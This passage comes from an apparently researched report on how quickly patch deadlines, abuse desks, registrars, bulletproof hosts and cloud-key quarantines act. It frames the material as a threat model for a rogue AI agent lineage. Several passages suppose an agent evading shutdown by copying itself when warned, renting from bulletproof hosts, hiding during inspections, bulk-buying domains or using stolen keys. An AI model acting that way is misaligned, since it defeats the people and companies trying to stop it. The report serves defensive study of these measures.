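Beardsley, the former CISA official, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch in three days, and expects such deadlines to be frequent. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Many agencies have small security teams and incomplete lists of their own equipment.

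CISA replies that few flaws will fall under the rule. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that at one large agency only 1% of flaws needed patching within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade (CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). Postponing minor repairs is supposed to free staff for urgent ones. CISA also offers to help agencies that struggle (The Record, *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*).

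Butera and Beardsley could both be right. Exploited flaws are a tiny fraction of all flaws, so a rule aimed mainly at them will always cover a small percentage. But 1% of a large agency's flaws could still mean an urgent job every week, and CISA gave no count. Tenable notes that most exploited flaws give attackers total control. On an internet-facing machine, such a flaw triggers both the three-day deadline and the forensic check. Postponing 60% of flaws saves time only if staff had been patching them promptly.

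A bigger problem for CISA's case is that the rule is strictest for internet-facing systems, which include the routers that organisations take months to patch. A deadline can get managers to approve downtime sooner, but it doesn't shorten the testing.

Suppliers sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, and an agency might then have to disconnect an important system. Wiley Rein says CISA's guidance doesn't address this case. Even if an agency patches a zero-day by the deadline, an intruder may have got in first, so CISA added a forensic check for the most serious cases. In the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days.

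## How quickly hosting and domain companies act on abuse reports

Patching can keep an AI agent from breaking into a machine, but it can't shut down a server the agent has rented. That usually takes a complaint to the company that controls the server. Security groups have timed how long such complaints take to work, and a few researchers have run experiments to measure how much difference the complaints make.

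### From sender to customer

Suppose the agent from the opening example starts scanning other companies' networks for flaws. It rents its server from a reseller, which rents machines in bulk from a larger host. A security team at one of those companies notices the scans, looks up the abuse contact for the server's internet address, and finds the larger host's contact details.

An abuse report may get lost before anyone reads it. The malware-tracking project abuse.ch began sending automated reports to network owners in June 2018, and its *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018) lists what went wrong. Some addresses did not exist, and some mailboxes were full. Spam filters rejected reports because they contained the malicious link being reported. Other companies accepted mail only from their own customers, or required a web form that an automated sender could not fill in.

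If the report arrives, the host's staff have to decide whether it concerns them and whether to believe it. Worldstream (2026), a Dutch company that rents out servers, logs each notice, checks that the service is on its network, assesses the evidence and then chooses a measure. It received 8,265 notices in 2025 and acted on 1,642 (20%). Of the notices it did not act on, 35% concerned services outside its network, 26% did not identify the content or service clearly enough, 20% lacked evidence, and 17% concerned something already offline, while Worldstream disagreed that there was a violation in only 3%.

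If a notice is well founded, Worldstream may ask the customer to fix the problem by a deadline. It suspends the service if the customer does not act, or immediately in urgent cases. In the example, the host's customer is the reseller, which has to find out which of its own customers uses the address and write to that customer. Each company can add its own queue and deadline. Outsiders rarely see how long each step takes, though the seized records of another Dutch host are an exception.

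The last recipient of the abuse report is the agent itself. The owner of a hacked website would probably welcome the warning, but an agent trying to stay online could use the advance notice to copy itself elsewhere.

Hosts seldom act unless someone complains. The hosting company Worldstream took no measures on its own initiative in 2025. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Canali and colleagues, which found that most shared hosting companies did too little to detect hacked sites. Someone therefore has to care enough to send a report. Jhaveri and colleagues also write that banks quickly pursued phishing sites that imitated them but were less active against sites that recruited people to launder the proceeds, because those losses fell on many banks. An AI agent that rents servers and earns money without an obvious victim might attract few complaints.

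### Hosts, registrars and registries

Abuse reports about a hacked website usually go to its host, while reports about a site that criminals set up themselves often go to the registrar. Each domain name also falls under a registry, the organisation that runs a whole ending such as .top or .xyz.

| Who acts | Usual action | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Suspends the server or account | The program on that server | Copies elsewhere, and the domain name, which can point to a new server |
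| Registrar | Puts a hold on a name it sold | Traffic that relies on the name | The server, under its numerical address or another name |
| Registry | Puts a hold on any name with its ending | Traffic that relies on the name | The server, under its numerical address or another name |

An agent that only sends outbound requests, to its model provider and the websites it uses, does not need a domain name, so registrars and registries would have nothing to suspend. They could do more against a lineage that runs fake websites or whose copies find each other through a domain name.

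### Two averages from URLhaus

abuse.ch, which runs URLhaus, a public list of web addresses that distribute malware, measured how long malware stayed online after it sent the host a report. For 38,924 reports in 2018, the mean was 3 days 2 hours. Of the at least 600 hosts it had notified, 104 (16%) averaged under six hours and 13 averaged under one hour. The slowest averaged almost 20 days.

By January 2019 the mean takedown time had risen to 8 days 10 hours, according to abuse.ch (2019). Hosts may have become slower, but some of the increase probably comes from the longer observation period. URLhaus began timing in August 2018, so sites that stayed up for months could only be counted in the second mean, once they went offline. The mean for Chinanet's main network went from 1 day 10 hours to about 40 days in under four months, which looks more like old cases closing than a sudden change in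 how its staff handled reports.

URLhaus counted 151 active malware addresses at the Italian host Criticalcase in October 2018 and the same number in January 2019. The host's mean takedown time was 21 hours 58 minutes both times. Criticalcase had apparently removed none of the 151 addresses in between, but its mean was far shorter than average because it included only sites that had gone offline.

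These figures are old, and there is no newer mean. In November 2026, abuse.ch's *Statistics* page for URLhaus showed only a notice that the figures were unavailable.

### Experiments with abuse reports

Tracking a reported site shows when it went offline, but not whether the report was the reason. Owners sometimes find malware themselves, and attackers abandon sites. To measure the effect of a report, researchers need a comparable group of sites that they do not report.

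In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015) ran a trial of this kind on websites that the Asprox botnet had hacked. Between December 2014 and January 2015, a private source gave them 7,013 addresses that nobody else had reported. They drew a random sample of nearly 500 and left about half unreported as a control group. They reported each of the others to both the host and the site's owner.

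The researchers randomly varied the apparent sender of each report between an unknown researcher with a Gmail account, Delft University of Technology, and the established anti-malware organisation StopBadware. Otherwise, the reports differed only in a link to advice on the sender's own website. The researchers then checked each site for 16 days. Because Asprox changed its methods partway through, they analysed two campaigns separately.

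| Sender | First campaign: clean after 16 days | Median for cleaned sites | Second campaign: clean after 16 days | Median for cleaned sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 35% of 17 | 14 days | 26% of 229 | 8 days |
| Individual | 70% of 23 | 4 days | 49% of 57 | 2.5 days |
| University | 65% of 17 | 4 days | 44% of 61 | 3 days |
| StopBadware | 81% of 20 | 2 days | 48% of 62 | 1.5 days |

Reports led to more cleanups in both campaigns. In the second, 47% of all reported sites were clean after 16 days, compared with 26% of unreported ones. So for every 100 sites reported, about 21 of the 47 cleanups happened because of the reports. URLhaus's method would have attributed all 47 to the hosts.

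After five days, 35% to 37% of reported sites in the second campaign were clean, compared with 10% of unreported ones. The gap did not widen after that, so a report that had not worked by then probably would not work later.

The medians in the table leave out every site that was still infected. In the second campaign, fewer than half the sites in each group were cleaned up within 16 days, so the median time for all sites was longer than that, even when the report came from StopBadware.

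Cetin and colleagues found no significant effect of the sender's reputation. The second campaign supports this well, because the three senders got similar results. The first campaign had only about 20 sites per group, too few to rule out a real advantage for StopBadware. Researchers would struggle to tell whether reputation matters through tracking alone, because well-known organisations may report clearer cases or write better reports than individuals do.

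The content of a report seems to matter more. Cetin and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Vasek and Moore varied how detailed reports about malware sites were. After 16 days, 62% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 45% of those with no report. A minimal notice made no difference. Worldstream's rejection of reports that lack details or evidence fits this result.

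The Asprox trial sent messages to both the host and the owner of each reported site, so it did not compare recipients. However, 173 of the 240 messages to owners bounced, mostly because the standard abuse address did not exist, while only one message to a host bounced. Hosts were therefore probably responsible for much of the improvement. Results also varied widely between hosts. All 14 infected sites in the sample on InMotion's two networks were clean by the end, compared with 8 of 38 at OVH. These counts include unreported sites, so they are only a rough guide to how each company handles reports.

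Replies were a poor indicator of whether hosts had acted. Only 89 of the 480 contacts replied, and 78 of those replies were automated. Yet 48% of the sites whose contacts never replied were clean after 16 days.

Cetin and colleagues attribute the lower clean-up rates in the second campaign to better concealment. The malicious file displayed an ordinary error message when someone opened it directly, and its location kept changing, so a host's staff could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. This is plausible, but sites were not randomly assigned to the two campaigns, so other differences could have contributed. An AI agent that kept its server quiet during inspections would cause the same difficulty.

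The analogy with rogue AI is also weaker because the owners of these websites were victims and had reason to want them clean. A host that closes a server rented by an agent loses a paying customer, so reports might work less well. But suspending a rented server is simpler than cleaning a hacked website that has to stay online.

### How long abusive domains last

The DNS Research Federation, a non-profit, tracks about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day. It counts a report as resolved only if the registrar or registry has disabled the domain name. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the share of reports resolved within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%, and the share resolved within seven days rose from 20% to about 55%. When companies did disable a name, they took nine days on average.

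Phishing sites usually disappear much sooner than that, after a median of about five and a half hours in Lee and colleagues' data, so a site may have gone offline well before a registrar disables its domain name.

The NetBeacon Institute, run by the organisation behind .org, has published monthly rates of 80% to 90%. Much of the difference arises because NetBeacon gives companies 30 days to act. The Federation also believes that NetBeacon includes removals by hosts. In addition, NetBeacon counts a name only once in 30 days, while the Federation counts it again on each day that someone reports it, so slow cases weigh heavily in the Federation's figures. A name that stays up for a week and is reported every day adds seven cases, most of which will be unresolved after 24 hours.

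Registries made 64% of the removals that happened within a day and 54% of those within a week, but registrars made 56% of those within 90 days. Registrars took 4.3 days on average to disable malware domains, compared with 16.3 for registries. For phishing domains, registries were slightly faster, averaging 8.6 days compared with 9.6 for registrars.

This split is not very reliable. In November 2024, the DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation* attributed more than 75% of removals to registrars and about 20% to registries. The later results may differ because a few registries got much faster, as .top did, or because the Federation changed which reports it included. The registrars' lead at 90 days may be partly due to customers not renewing their domains, because the Federation counts an expired name as a registrar's action.

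NetBeacon Institute's *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell who acted. An error page might mean the host has suspended an account, or only that it blocks visitors from the researcher's location. If a domain name disappears, the customer may have deleted it. NetBeacon checks domain names at least every 12 hours, which should give more precise times than the Federation's checks after 1, 3, 7 and 14 days. In June 2026, NetBeacon still listed median removal times among the figures it planned to publish.

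Registrars vary as much as hosts do. In interim results to March 2025, the DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* found that most registrars with at least 50 reported domain names had disabled under 10% of them within 24 hours. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reports an average response time of 2.0 days for April 2026, up from 1.7 in March. It suspended 79% of the 10,314 names that people had complained about. Its response times are hard to compare with the Federation's figures because a company can count a reply to the person who complained as a response.

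### What registrars' contracts require

ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, sets by contract the duties of registrars and registries for endings such as .com. Since April 2024, a registrar with sufficient evidence that someone is using a domain name for phishing, malware or a botnet has had to act "promptly" to stop or disrupt the abuse. A registry must either act itself or pass the evidence to the registrar.

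ICANN's *Advisory* on these rules sets no time limit. In one example, a registrar receives a report about a five-day-old domain name that imitates a bank and suspends the name within two business days. In another, a phishing page appears on one dealer's section of a car company's website. Suspending the domain name would cut off the company's email and the other dealers' sections, so the registrar asks the company to remove the page instead. The registrar investigates and sends that request within three business days, but the page may stay up longer.

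The DNS Research Federation describes 24 hours as the standard in these contracts and treats longer averages as violations. This appears to be a misreading, because the 24-hour rule it quotes requires companies to review well-founded reports of illegal activity, not to disable the domain name. ICANN also states that the times in its own examples are not requirements.

Removal rates have risen since the new rules began. SIDN's *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* reports that the share of abuse reports leading to action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024. The Federation's rates also rose, but the Federation thought it was too early to credit the rules. There is no control group, so better tools or a change in criminals' habits could have produced the same improvement.

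ICANN handles few individual cases. In the year to May, it closed an average of 11 phishing cases a month after a registrar suspended the name (ICANN, 2026). Its influence probably comes more from the threat that a company could lose its contract. In April, ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) set out plans to review five to seven companies each quarter, choosing those with the worst signs of abuse. One test of success will be whether abusive names at those companies stay up for less time.

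A registrar that finds one malicious name has no contractual duty to check the same customer's other names, according to ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025). Many registrars also let new customers buy names in bulk through an automated interface. An AI agent could therefore buy a hundred names at once and lose each one only after somebody reported it. ICANN's staff recommended developing rules on both problems.

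Some botnets generate hundreds of possible domain names a day across many top-level domains, and police have to contact each registry separately to block them. The staff recommended trying voluntary guidance first to address this.

### European law and the large hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to hosting companies since February 2024. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a host must confirm receipt of a notice and tell the sender its decision "without undue delay", and must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". Like ICANN's contracts, these provisions do not set a deadline in hours.

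The Act requires companies to publish figures on how they handle notices. For 2025, Worldstream reports a median of 48 hours from notice to action, and 24 hours for notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with official status as reporters of illegal content. Worldstream received only seven notices from trusted flaggers, so the difference is only weak evidence that formal status helps where an impressive email address did not. Medians of exactly 24 and 48 hours also look more like figures rounded to whole days, or targets, than precise measurements.

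The largest hosts receive far more reports. OVHcloud, Europe's largest cloud provider, received 3.3 million between 17 February and the end of 2024, or more than 10,000 a day, according to *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency*, a transcription of the company's figures. Of these, 28% were within the scope of the EU's Digital Services Act, and 86% of those concerned intellectual property. A report about an AI agent's server would arrive among all the others, so sorting reports quickly may matter as much as investigating them.

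Companies may respond faster to requests from the authorities. The French registrar and host Gandi took a median of 7.7 hours to answer official requests for information in the year to February 2025, according to its *Digital Service Act* report. Worldstream took 24 hours. But handing over a customer's details is a different task from closing the customer's server, and Worldstream received no official orders to remove anything in 2025.

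Arnold (2026), writing for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, reports that some heavily abused networks dealt more effectively with botnet command-and-control servers in the second half of 2025. Law enforcement was also putting more pressure on criminal hosting then, so the Act may have had little to do with the improvement.

*Evaluation of Anti-Abuse Strategies Among Hosting Providers* (Niu, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the Act's effect on Dutch hosts more directly. It found no statistically significant drop in the trend of malicious internet addresses after the Act took effect. Hosts that complied more fully did not clearly have less malware either.

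This is evidence against a large fall in abuse, but hosts could still have been responding faster. The number of malicious addresses at any moment depends on how quickly attackers set them up and how long each one lasts. If hosts closed servers twice as fast while attackers opened them twice as fast, the number would stay the same.

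## One hosting company's own records of 1.3 million abuse reports

*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) gives a rare view from inside a Dutch hosting company. It uses records seized when financial investigators raided the company on 22 September 2020 to trace how the company handled 1.3 million abuse reports over nine years.

The paper does not name the company, which has run its own data centre in the Netherlands since the early 2000s. It had thousands of customers and a handful of staff, traded under three brand names in the period studied, and moved its registration to the Seychelles. It was still in business in 2025. Police, security firms and journalists have called it a bulletproof host, meaning one that sells resistance to abuse reports or has a reputation for it. A rogue AI lineage would have good reason to rent from such a company.

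### Matching reports to notifications

The records come from a customer-service database and two abuse mailboxes, and run from August 2011 to the raid. After removing spam and duplicates, the researchers had 1,309,540 reports from 9,594 senders. About 87% of the reports contained one of the company's internet addresses, and the researchers matched nearly all of those reports to a customer using the company's logs of who rented which address. In total, 3,114 customers had at least one report against them.

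The researchers measured time to notify, which is how long the host took to message the customer concerned after receiving a report. The company sent 9,227 such messages. It sent 1,891 of them in the same ticket as the original report, so these were easy to match. For the other 7,336, the researchers searched the two weeks before each message for reports that mentioned the same internet address. They found at least one report for 4,216 messages and none for 3,120. A single message could answer many reports, in one case 1,575 spam complaints from the same day.

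In doubtful cases, Bijmans and colleagues assumed that the company had notified the customer. When a message matched no report in the records, they assumed it answered a report that had not been recorded, perhaps because someone had made it by telephone. They counted 3,120 such reports, 9% of the 34,240 they counted as leading to a notification, so their method probably overstates how often the company notified customers.

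### Rates and times

| Subject of the report | Reports | Led to a notification | Median time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| Botnet control servers and denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34.0 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
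| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |
| Unknown | 48,167 | 7.5% | 44.5 hours |
| All | 1,309,540 | 2.6% | 48.0 hours |

Copyright complaints make up three-quarters of the total and pull the overall rate down. Without them, 9.7% of reports led to a notification.

The medians cover only the reports that led to a notification. About 11 of every 100 reports about botnets and DDoS attacks did, and roughly half of those notifications came within 27.5 hours. So the company had acted on only five or six of every 100 reports by then.

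Even for answered reports, the matching method may make the company look faster than it was. A separate message sent more than two weeks after the only report counts as unmatched, which removes some of the longest delays. Repeated complaints can also lower the median delay. Suppose people report a server on days 1, 6 and 10, and the company writes to the customer on day 11. The delays are 10, 5 and 1 days, so the median is 5, although the customer got no warning until 10 days after the first report.

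M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, recommends treating malware and phishing as more urgent than spam. But the company notified customers about spam more than twice as often as about malware and phishing, and in half the time.

### After the customer was told

The study did not measure how long it took to remove the abuse after a customer was notified. Customers' deadlines depended on the type of complaint. They had six hours to deal with a botnet server listed by the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, and the company automatically suspended those who did not react. Customers had up to 24 hours to deal with child sexual abuse material.

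Even when a customer removed the reported material, its business could continue. One customer's image-hosting sites drew 585 reports of child sexual abuse material in four years. The customer acted quickly on most of them, but reports kept coming until police forced the company to shut the site down.

The researchers found only four customers whose contracts the company had ended over abuse, all for DDoS attacks. A reseller with more than 18,000 reports about malware, phishing and password guessing kept its account. In December 2014 the company took another reseller's servers offline, complaining that all of them were running scans or password-guessing attacks, but after some negotiation business resumed as before. An AI agent that gave up one server when asked and kept its account would have lost little at this company.

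### Complaints that could hurt the company

Whether the company acted depended heavily on who complained. The table gives the rates for some of the reporters that the study singles out.

| Reporter or route | Subject | Led to a notification |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own takedown website | Child sexual abuse material | 94% |
| Spamhaus | Botnet control servers | 84% |
| Spamhaus | Scanning and comment spam | 83% |
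| Netcraft, a takedown company | Phishing | 72% |
| Spamhaus | Spam | 60% |
| PhishLabs, a takedown company | Phishing | 54% |
| Dutch child-protection hotline | Child sexual abuse material | 24% |
| British child-protection hotline | Child sexual abuse material | 16% |
| NetResult, a copyright-complaint service | Copyright | 0.3% |
| A researcher's automated decoy system | Comment spam | 0% of 30,467 |

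Spamhaus publishes lists of internet addresses that many mail servers use to reject email. If a host does not deal with a listed address, Spamhaus can extend the listing to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the host's whole network. Email from innocent customers then bounces. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, only the provider can request removal from the list, once the abuse has stopped.

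This happened to the company in 2011. It did not care about Spamhaus's first listings, as it admitted in a message to one customer that December. Spamhaus then listed larger blocks of the company's addresses and finally all of them, and thousands of people could not send email.

The company also responded to Level 3, a large network with which it exchanged traffic directly. Level 3 forwarded complaints about breaches of its rules, and the company sent 93 notifications in response. Bijmans and colleagues suggest that the company feared losing the connection. They do not say how many complaints Level 3 forwarded, so the evidence is weaker than for Spamhaus.

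Legal pressure also worked, at least for the complaints that carried it. The company told customers that it could not risk trouble with BREIN, a Dutch copyright watchdog, and gave them 12 to 24 hours to comply. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, forwarded more than 30,000 complaints from various sources, and the company acted on those from BREIN and ignored others. All of them arrived through Cloudflare, so the company probably treated BREIN's differently because it feared BREIN.

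While the Dutch government was pressing hosts to remove child sexual abuse material, the company set up a website for takedown requests. Notification rates for this material rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020. The company told customers it was passing on complaints only because the authorities demanded it. The two hotlines' low rates suggest that coming from a trusted organisation was not enough to get a complaint passed on.

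Better evidence in the reports could explain some of these differences. Netcraft and PhishLabs check each case and send detailed reports, and more detailed reports improved clean-up in Vasek and Moore's trial. But the company's messages show that it was also afraid of losing business. That may be why the sender mattered here but not in the Asprox trial, where StopBadware had a good reputation but could not cut off a host's email.

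The company did not always stop abuse when pressured. It offered some customers on Spamhaus's lists a way to send email through unlisted addresses. After complaints from the English Premier League, it asked a customer to move a streaming server to a "more offshore" address. It had to reconsider this practice when the league took legal action in 2018.

Individual and automated reports had little effect. At least 57,562 came from Fail2Ban, a program that can send a complaint after repeated failed logins, and these rarely led to a notification. The company received 29,623 reports about one customer's scanning and similar abuse within two years, with no apparent effect on how often it acted. When another customer's scanning produced complaints every hour in July 2020, the company asked for an introduction page and a way for people to opt out. An AI agent scanning for vulnerable machines would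 probably trigger the same kind of automated report.

DDoS attacks were an exception because they slowed the company's own network. The company detected some of them without any outside report and restricted the customer's connection.

### Missing messages and other hosts

The database is missing only 0.3% of its tickets. The mailboxes, which cover 2019 and 2020, are less reliable. Nearly 80% of their messages were in folders whose names began with "Ignore", and Bijmans and colleagues suspect that staff deleted other messages.

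The dataset could be missing many reports. The researchers found more than 38,000 automatic replies telling CyberTip, a Canadian hotline, to use the takedown website instead of email, but the dataset contains only 9,247 reports of child sexual abuse material and other harmful content from all senders over nine years. If each reply answered a separate report, at least 29,000 reports are missing. If the company took no other action on those, its notification rate for this category was at most 11%, rather than 45.6%. Many of the messages may have been repeats, but the high rates for 2019 and 2020 are still doubtful.

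The company's rates also changed a lot over the nine years. In 2012 it notified customers about 68% of the few botnet and DDoS reports it received, compared with 11.1% for the whole period. The records end before the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives priority to reports from trusted flaggers. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) describes that priority as a duty of online platforms, so it may not help with a company that only rents out servers.

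Bijmans and colleagues do not apply their percentages to the whole industry, and ordinary hosts probably do better. For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries. Almost all said they would remove malicious content if they had evidence of active abuse such as phishing or malware. Those familiar with such reports said they considered strong evidence no matter who sent it. These are the companies' own descriptions, and hosts that ignore abuse are unlikely to volunteer for interviews.

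These hosts also favored some of the same senders, generally dealing promptly with reports from police, national security teams and established security companies. The Dutch company's low rates may therefore be unusual, but its preference for certain senders is probably more common.

### Hosts with no network to threaten

Blocklists and threats of disconnection worked on the Dutch company because it had its own addresses and network connections. MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018, had no network of its own. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) describes its business using its seized database. Outside sellers rented servers from 394 hosting companies, most of them unsuspecting, and offered the servers through MaxiDed. The sellers stated which kinds of abuse they allowed. Typical prices were only 40% to 54% higher than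 for servers where abuse was not allowed.

Complaints about these servers went to the companies that owned them, and blocklisting harmed those companies' networks, not MaxiDed's. Even in the worst-affected group, the owners shut down only 23% of servers before the lease ended. Customers paid in advance and got no refund, so they took shorter leases for riskier activities. The median lease was 31 days for servers that allowed faked sender addresses, a common tool in DDoS attacks, compared with about 90 days for file sharing.

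MaxiDed could replace a blocked address quickly. When one customer's server stopped responding, the company supplied a new address. The customer then admitted to running a botnet control server and DDoS malware on the server, and asked MaxiDed to reinstall the operating system. MaxiDed did so and expected the server to be back within minutes.

Spamhaus now pressures the businesses that supply bulletproof hosts, particularly network carriers and brokers who lease out internet addresses. Arnold (2026), in *Bulletproof Hosting*, writes that even the most stubborn suppliers eventually drop these hosts, but gives no figures for how many do or how long it takes. Some suppliers have set up decoy companies to keep serving the hosts.

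Police can seize a host's servers, but this may take years. In November 2025, Dutch police seized thousands of servers from a self-described bulletproof host that had appeared in more than 80 investigations since 2022, according to Police Netherlands' *Thousands of servers seized in massive cybercrime investigation* (2025).

Other companies can also take over a host's equipment. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported the arrest of the co-owners of two Dutch hosting companies that had taken over the infrastructure of Stark Industries, which the EU sanctioned in 2025. Investigators seized more than 800 servers on 18 May 2026. The security company ELLIO had been watching the network for a year, and its *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* found that the network kept scanning other people's machines after the seizure.

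## What planted cloud keys show about attackers and providers

Abuse desks take hours or days to act on complaints, but Amazon has restricted a leaked key to its cloud in about a minute, before anyone complained. A stolen key would be useful to a rogue AI lineage because it can give access to computers and AI models at the owner's expense. Researchers time both thieves and providers with planted keys, which they leak on purpose to record who uses them and when.

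An access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, consists of an identifier and a secret. Anyone with both can do whatever the account owner has permitted the key's user to do, which might be reading one file or starting hundreds of computers. The key works until the owner deactivates or deletes it, and Tenable's *Reducing the risk from misused AWS IAM user access keys* describes these keys as essentially permanent.

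In a typical experiment, a researcher creates an AWS user with few permissions and publishes its key. AWS logs each request made with the key, including the time, the sender's internet address and software, the action requested, and whether AWS allowed it. Some researchers instead use canary tokens, ready-made keys that trigger an alert when someone tries them. Neither method detects that a thief has copied a key until someone uses it, so these experiments measure the time to first use, which may come well after discovery.

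### One key, second by second

On 21 March 2023 Tibor Hercz, a cloud consultant, deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code. The key only allowed its user to list the contents of one storage folder. Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* (2023) gives the times of the events that followed.

| Time | Event | Seconds since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33:12 | Hercz publishes the key | 0 |
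| 12:34:19 | AWS quarantines the key | 67 |
| 12:34:32 | A stranger's software first uses the key | 80 |
| 12:35:08 | Hercz receives a warning email from AWS | 116 |

In a key quarantine, a cloud provider that finds an exposed key automatically limits what the key can do but does not revoke it. AWS left Hercz to revoke the key and emailed to ask for confirmation that it was gone, saying the account otherwise faced suspension.

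AWS acted 13 seconds before the stranger did, but the trial is weak evidence of whether the quarantine worked. Hercz thought the stranger's requests got through because the restriction took a moment to take effect, but the log points to another reading. The article reproduces one of the stranger's requests, which AWS refused because the key had never had the necessary permission, so it would have failed without any quarantine.

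*CloudKeys in the Air* has better evidence on this point. For the study, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, leaked AWS keys on GitHub in 2023 and gave them generous permissions. AWS quarantined the keys within two minutes, and a criminal group began exploring the account about four minutes after that. The researchers then removed the quarantine to see what the group would do. The group's software sent more than 400 requests in seven minutes and started large virtual machines in several regions to mine cryptocurrency.

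Unit 42 concludes that the quarantine would have prevented this attack. But it also counted 474 machines that were probably mining for the same group over about five weeks that autumn. The group may have found those victims' keys in places AWS was not checking.

The group also ignored accounts that repeatedly leaked keys, so Unit 42 had to create a new account for each attempt. Other careful thieves may also avoid researchers' accounts, in which case planted keys mostly record the behaviour of people who try every key they find.

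### Where the key leaks

Since at least 2020, attackers have used keys planted on GitHub within minutes. Comparitech's 2020 test, *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, recorded most of the misuse within an hour of the leak. When the researchers planted a second key with more permissions, attackers sent over 1,000 requests to start computers within a minute, and Amazon automatically suspended the user. First use took 80 seconds in Hercz's trial and up to five minutes in Unit 42's, so there is no sign that attackers on GitHub have become faster.

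Two tests from 2024 compared GitHub with other sites. ThreatDown's *You have one minute to save your leaked AWS credentials* reports the test by Cybenari, a security consultancy, and Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports the one by Clutch Security.

| Place | First use, Cybenari | First use, Clutch |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 127 seconds | Minutes |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Under 60 seconds | Never |
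| PyPI (Python packages) | 119 seconds | Hours |
| Pastebin (shared text) | 50 minutes | Hours |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | 6.9 days | Minutes |
| GitLab (code) | Never | 1 to 5 days |
| JSFiddle (web code) | Never | 1 to 5 days |

The two tests had similar results for GitHub but different results for most other places. Keys on npm were used fastest in one test and not at all in the other. Much of the difference is probably chance, because Cybenari used only one key in most places. Cybenari's own account, translated in prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, offers another explanation. Some legitimate services download and run every new package, which can trigger a planted key without a thief. However, one address repeatedly tried AWS requests with keys from both package sites, which looks more like theft. The "one minute" in ThreatDown's title still comes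 from npm, one of the least certain results in the table.

Keys planted on ordinary websites lasted longer. Cybenari's went unused for 47 hours after being moved to a more visible location, and one described in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024) lasted three days.

*Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a test from May in which researchers put keys on a server that resembled the ones AI applications run on. In six cases, strangers used a key roughly 30 to 105 seconds after a visitor read it, and in a seventh after 37 minutes. The older tests count from the leak instead, so these short times don't by themselves show that attackers have become much faster. The first theft happened on the second day of observation, so counting from the leak would give a result much closer to Cybenari's.

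The shorter measure is still useful to an owner who hopes to catch a thief in the act. AWS typically delivers its activity logs 5 to 15 minutes after a request, and most of these thieves had finished their first check by then.

Shutting down the server that leaked the keys did not stop attackers from trying to use them either. At least 17 hours later, machines that had never visited the researchers' server were still trying a stolen key, so someone had evidently passed it on. Deleting a file from GitHub also leaves any key in it exposed, because the project's history keeps the old version. In *Secret leakage risks*, GitHub therefore tells owners to revoke and replace the key as well.

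### Why the scanning agreement matters

In April 2024 a security researcher deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitLab, a smaller rival of GitHub. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac, 2024) reports that for a week GitLab raised no alarm, AWS did not quarantine the key, and no attacker used it. The researcher then turned on GitLab's secret detection, which is off by default, using a trial of the paid plan that includes an automatic response. When the researcher leaked a key again, AWS quarantined it after 22 seconds and sent a warning email five seconds later.

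AWS could evidently act in seconds, but only once somebody told it about the key. Under a scanning agreement, a code site automatically searches what its users publish for text in the format of a provider's keys and reports any match to the provider. GitHub does this for AWS at no charge. AWS has decided in advance how to respond, so nobody has to read a complaint or judge whether it is true.

GitHub publishes a live feed of new activity, which thieves watch for keys. According to ramimac, GitHub delays the feed slightly so that its own scanner can find the keys first. GitLab makes new material harder to find, which may be why no thief tried the keys planted there.

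An agreement does not guarantee a fast response. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which the company made 75 private GitHub projects, each containing a key, public for between one minute and 12 hours. An outsider first used a key after six minutes. AWS took four and a half to nine hours to impose the quarantine, but it did so even for projects that had been public for only a minute.

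According to Codatus, GitHub reported each key to AWS as soon as the project became public. If so, the delay was at AWS. Codatus is developing a paid service that warns customers when a project becomes public, so it had a reason to look for this gap. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat 67 seconds as AWS's normal response time.

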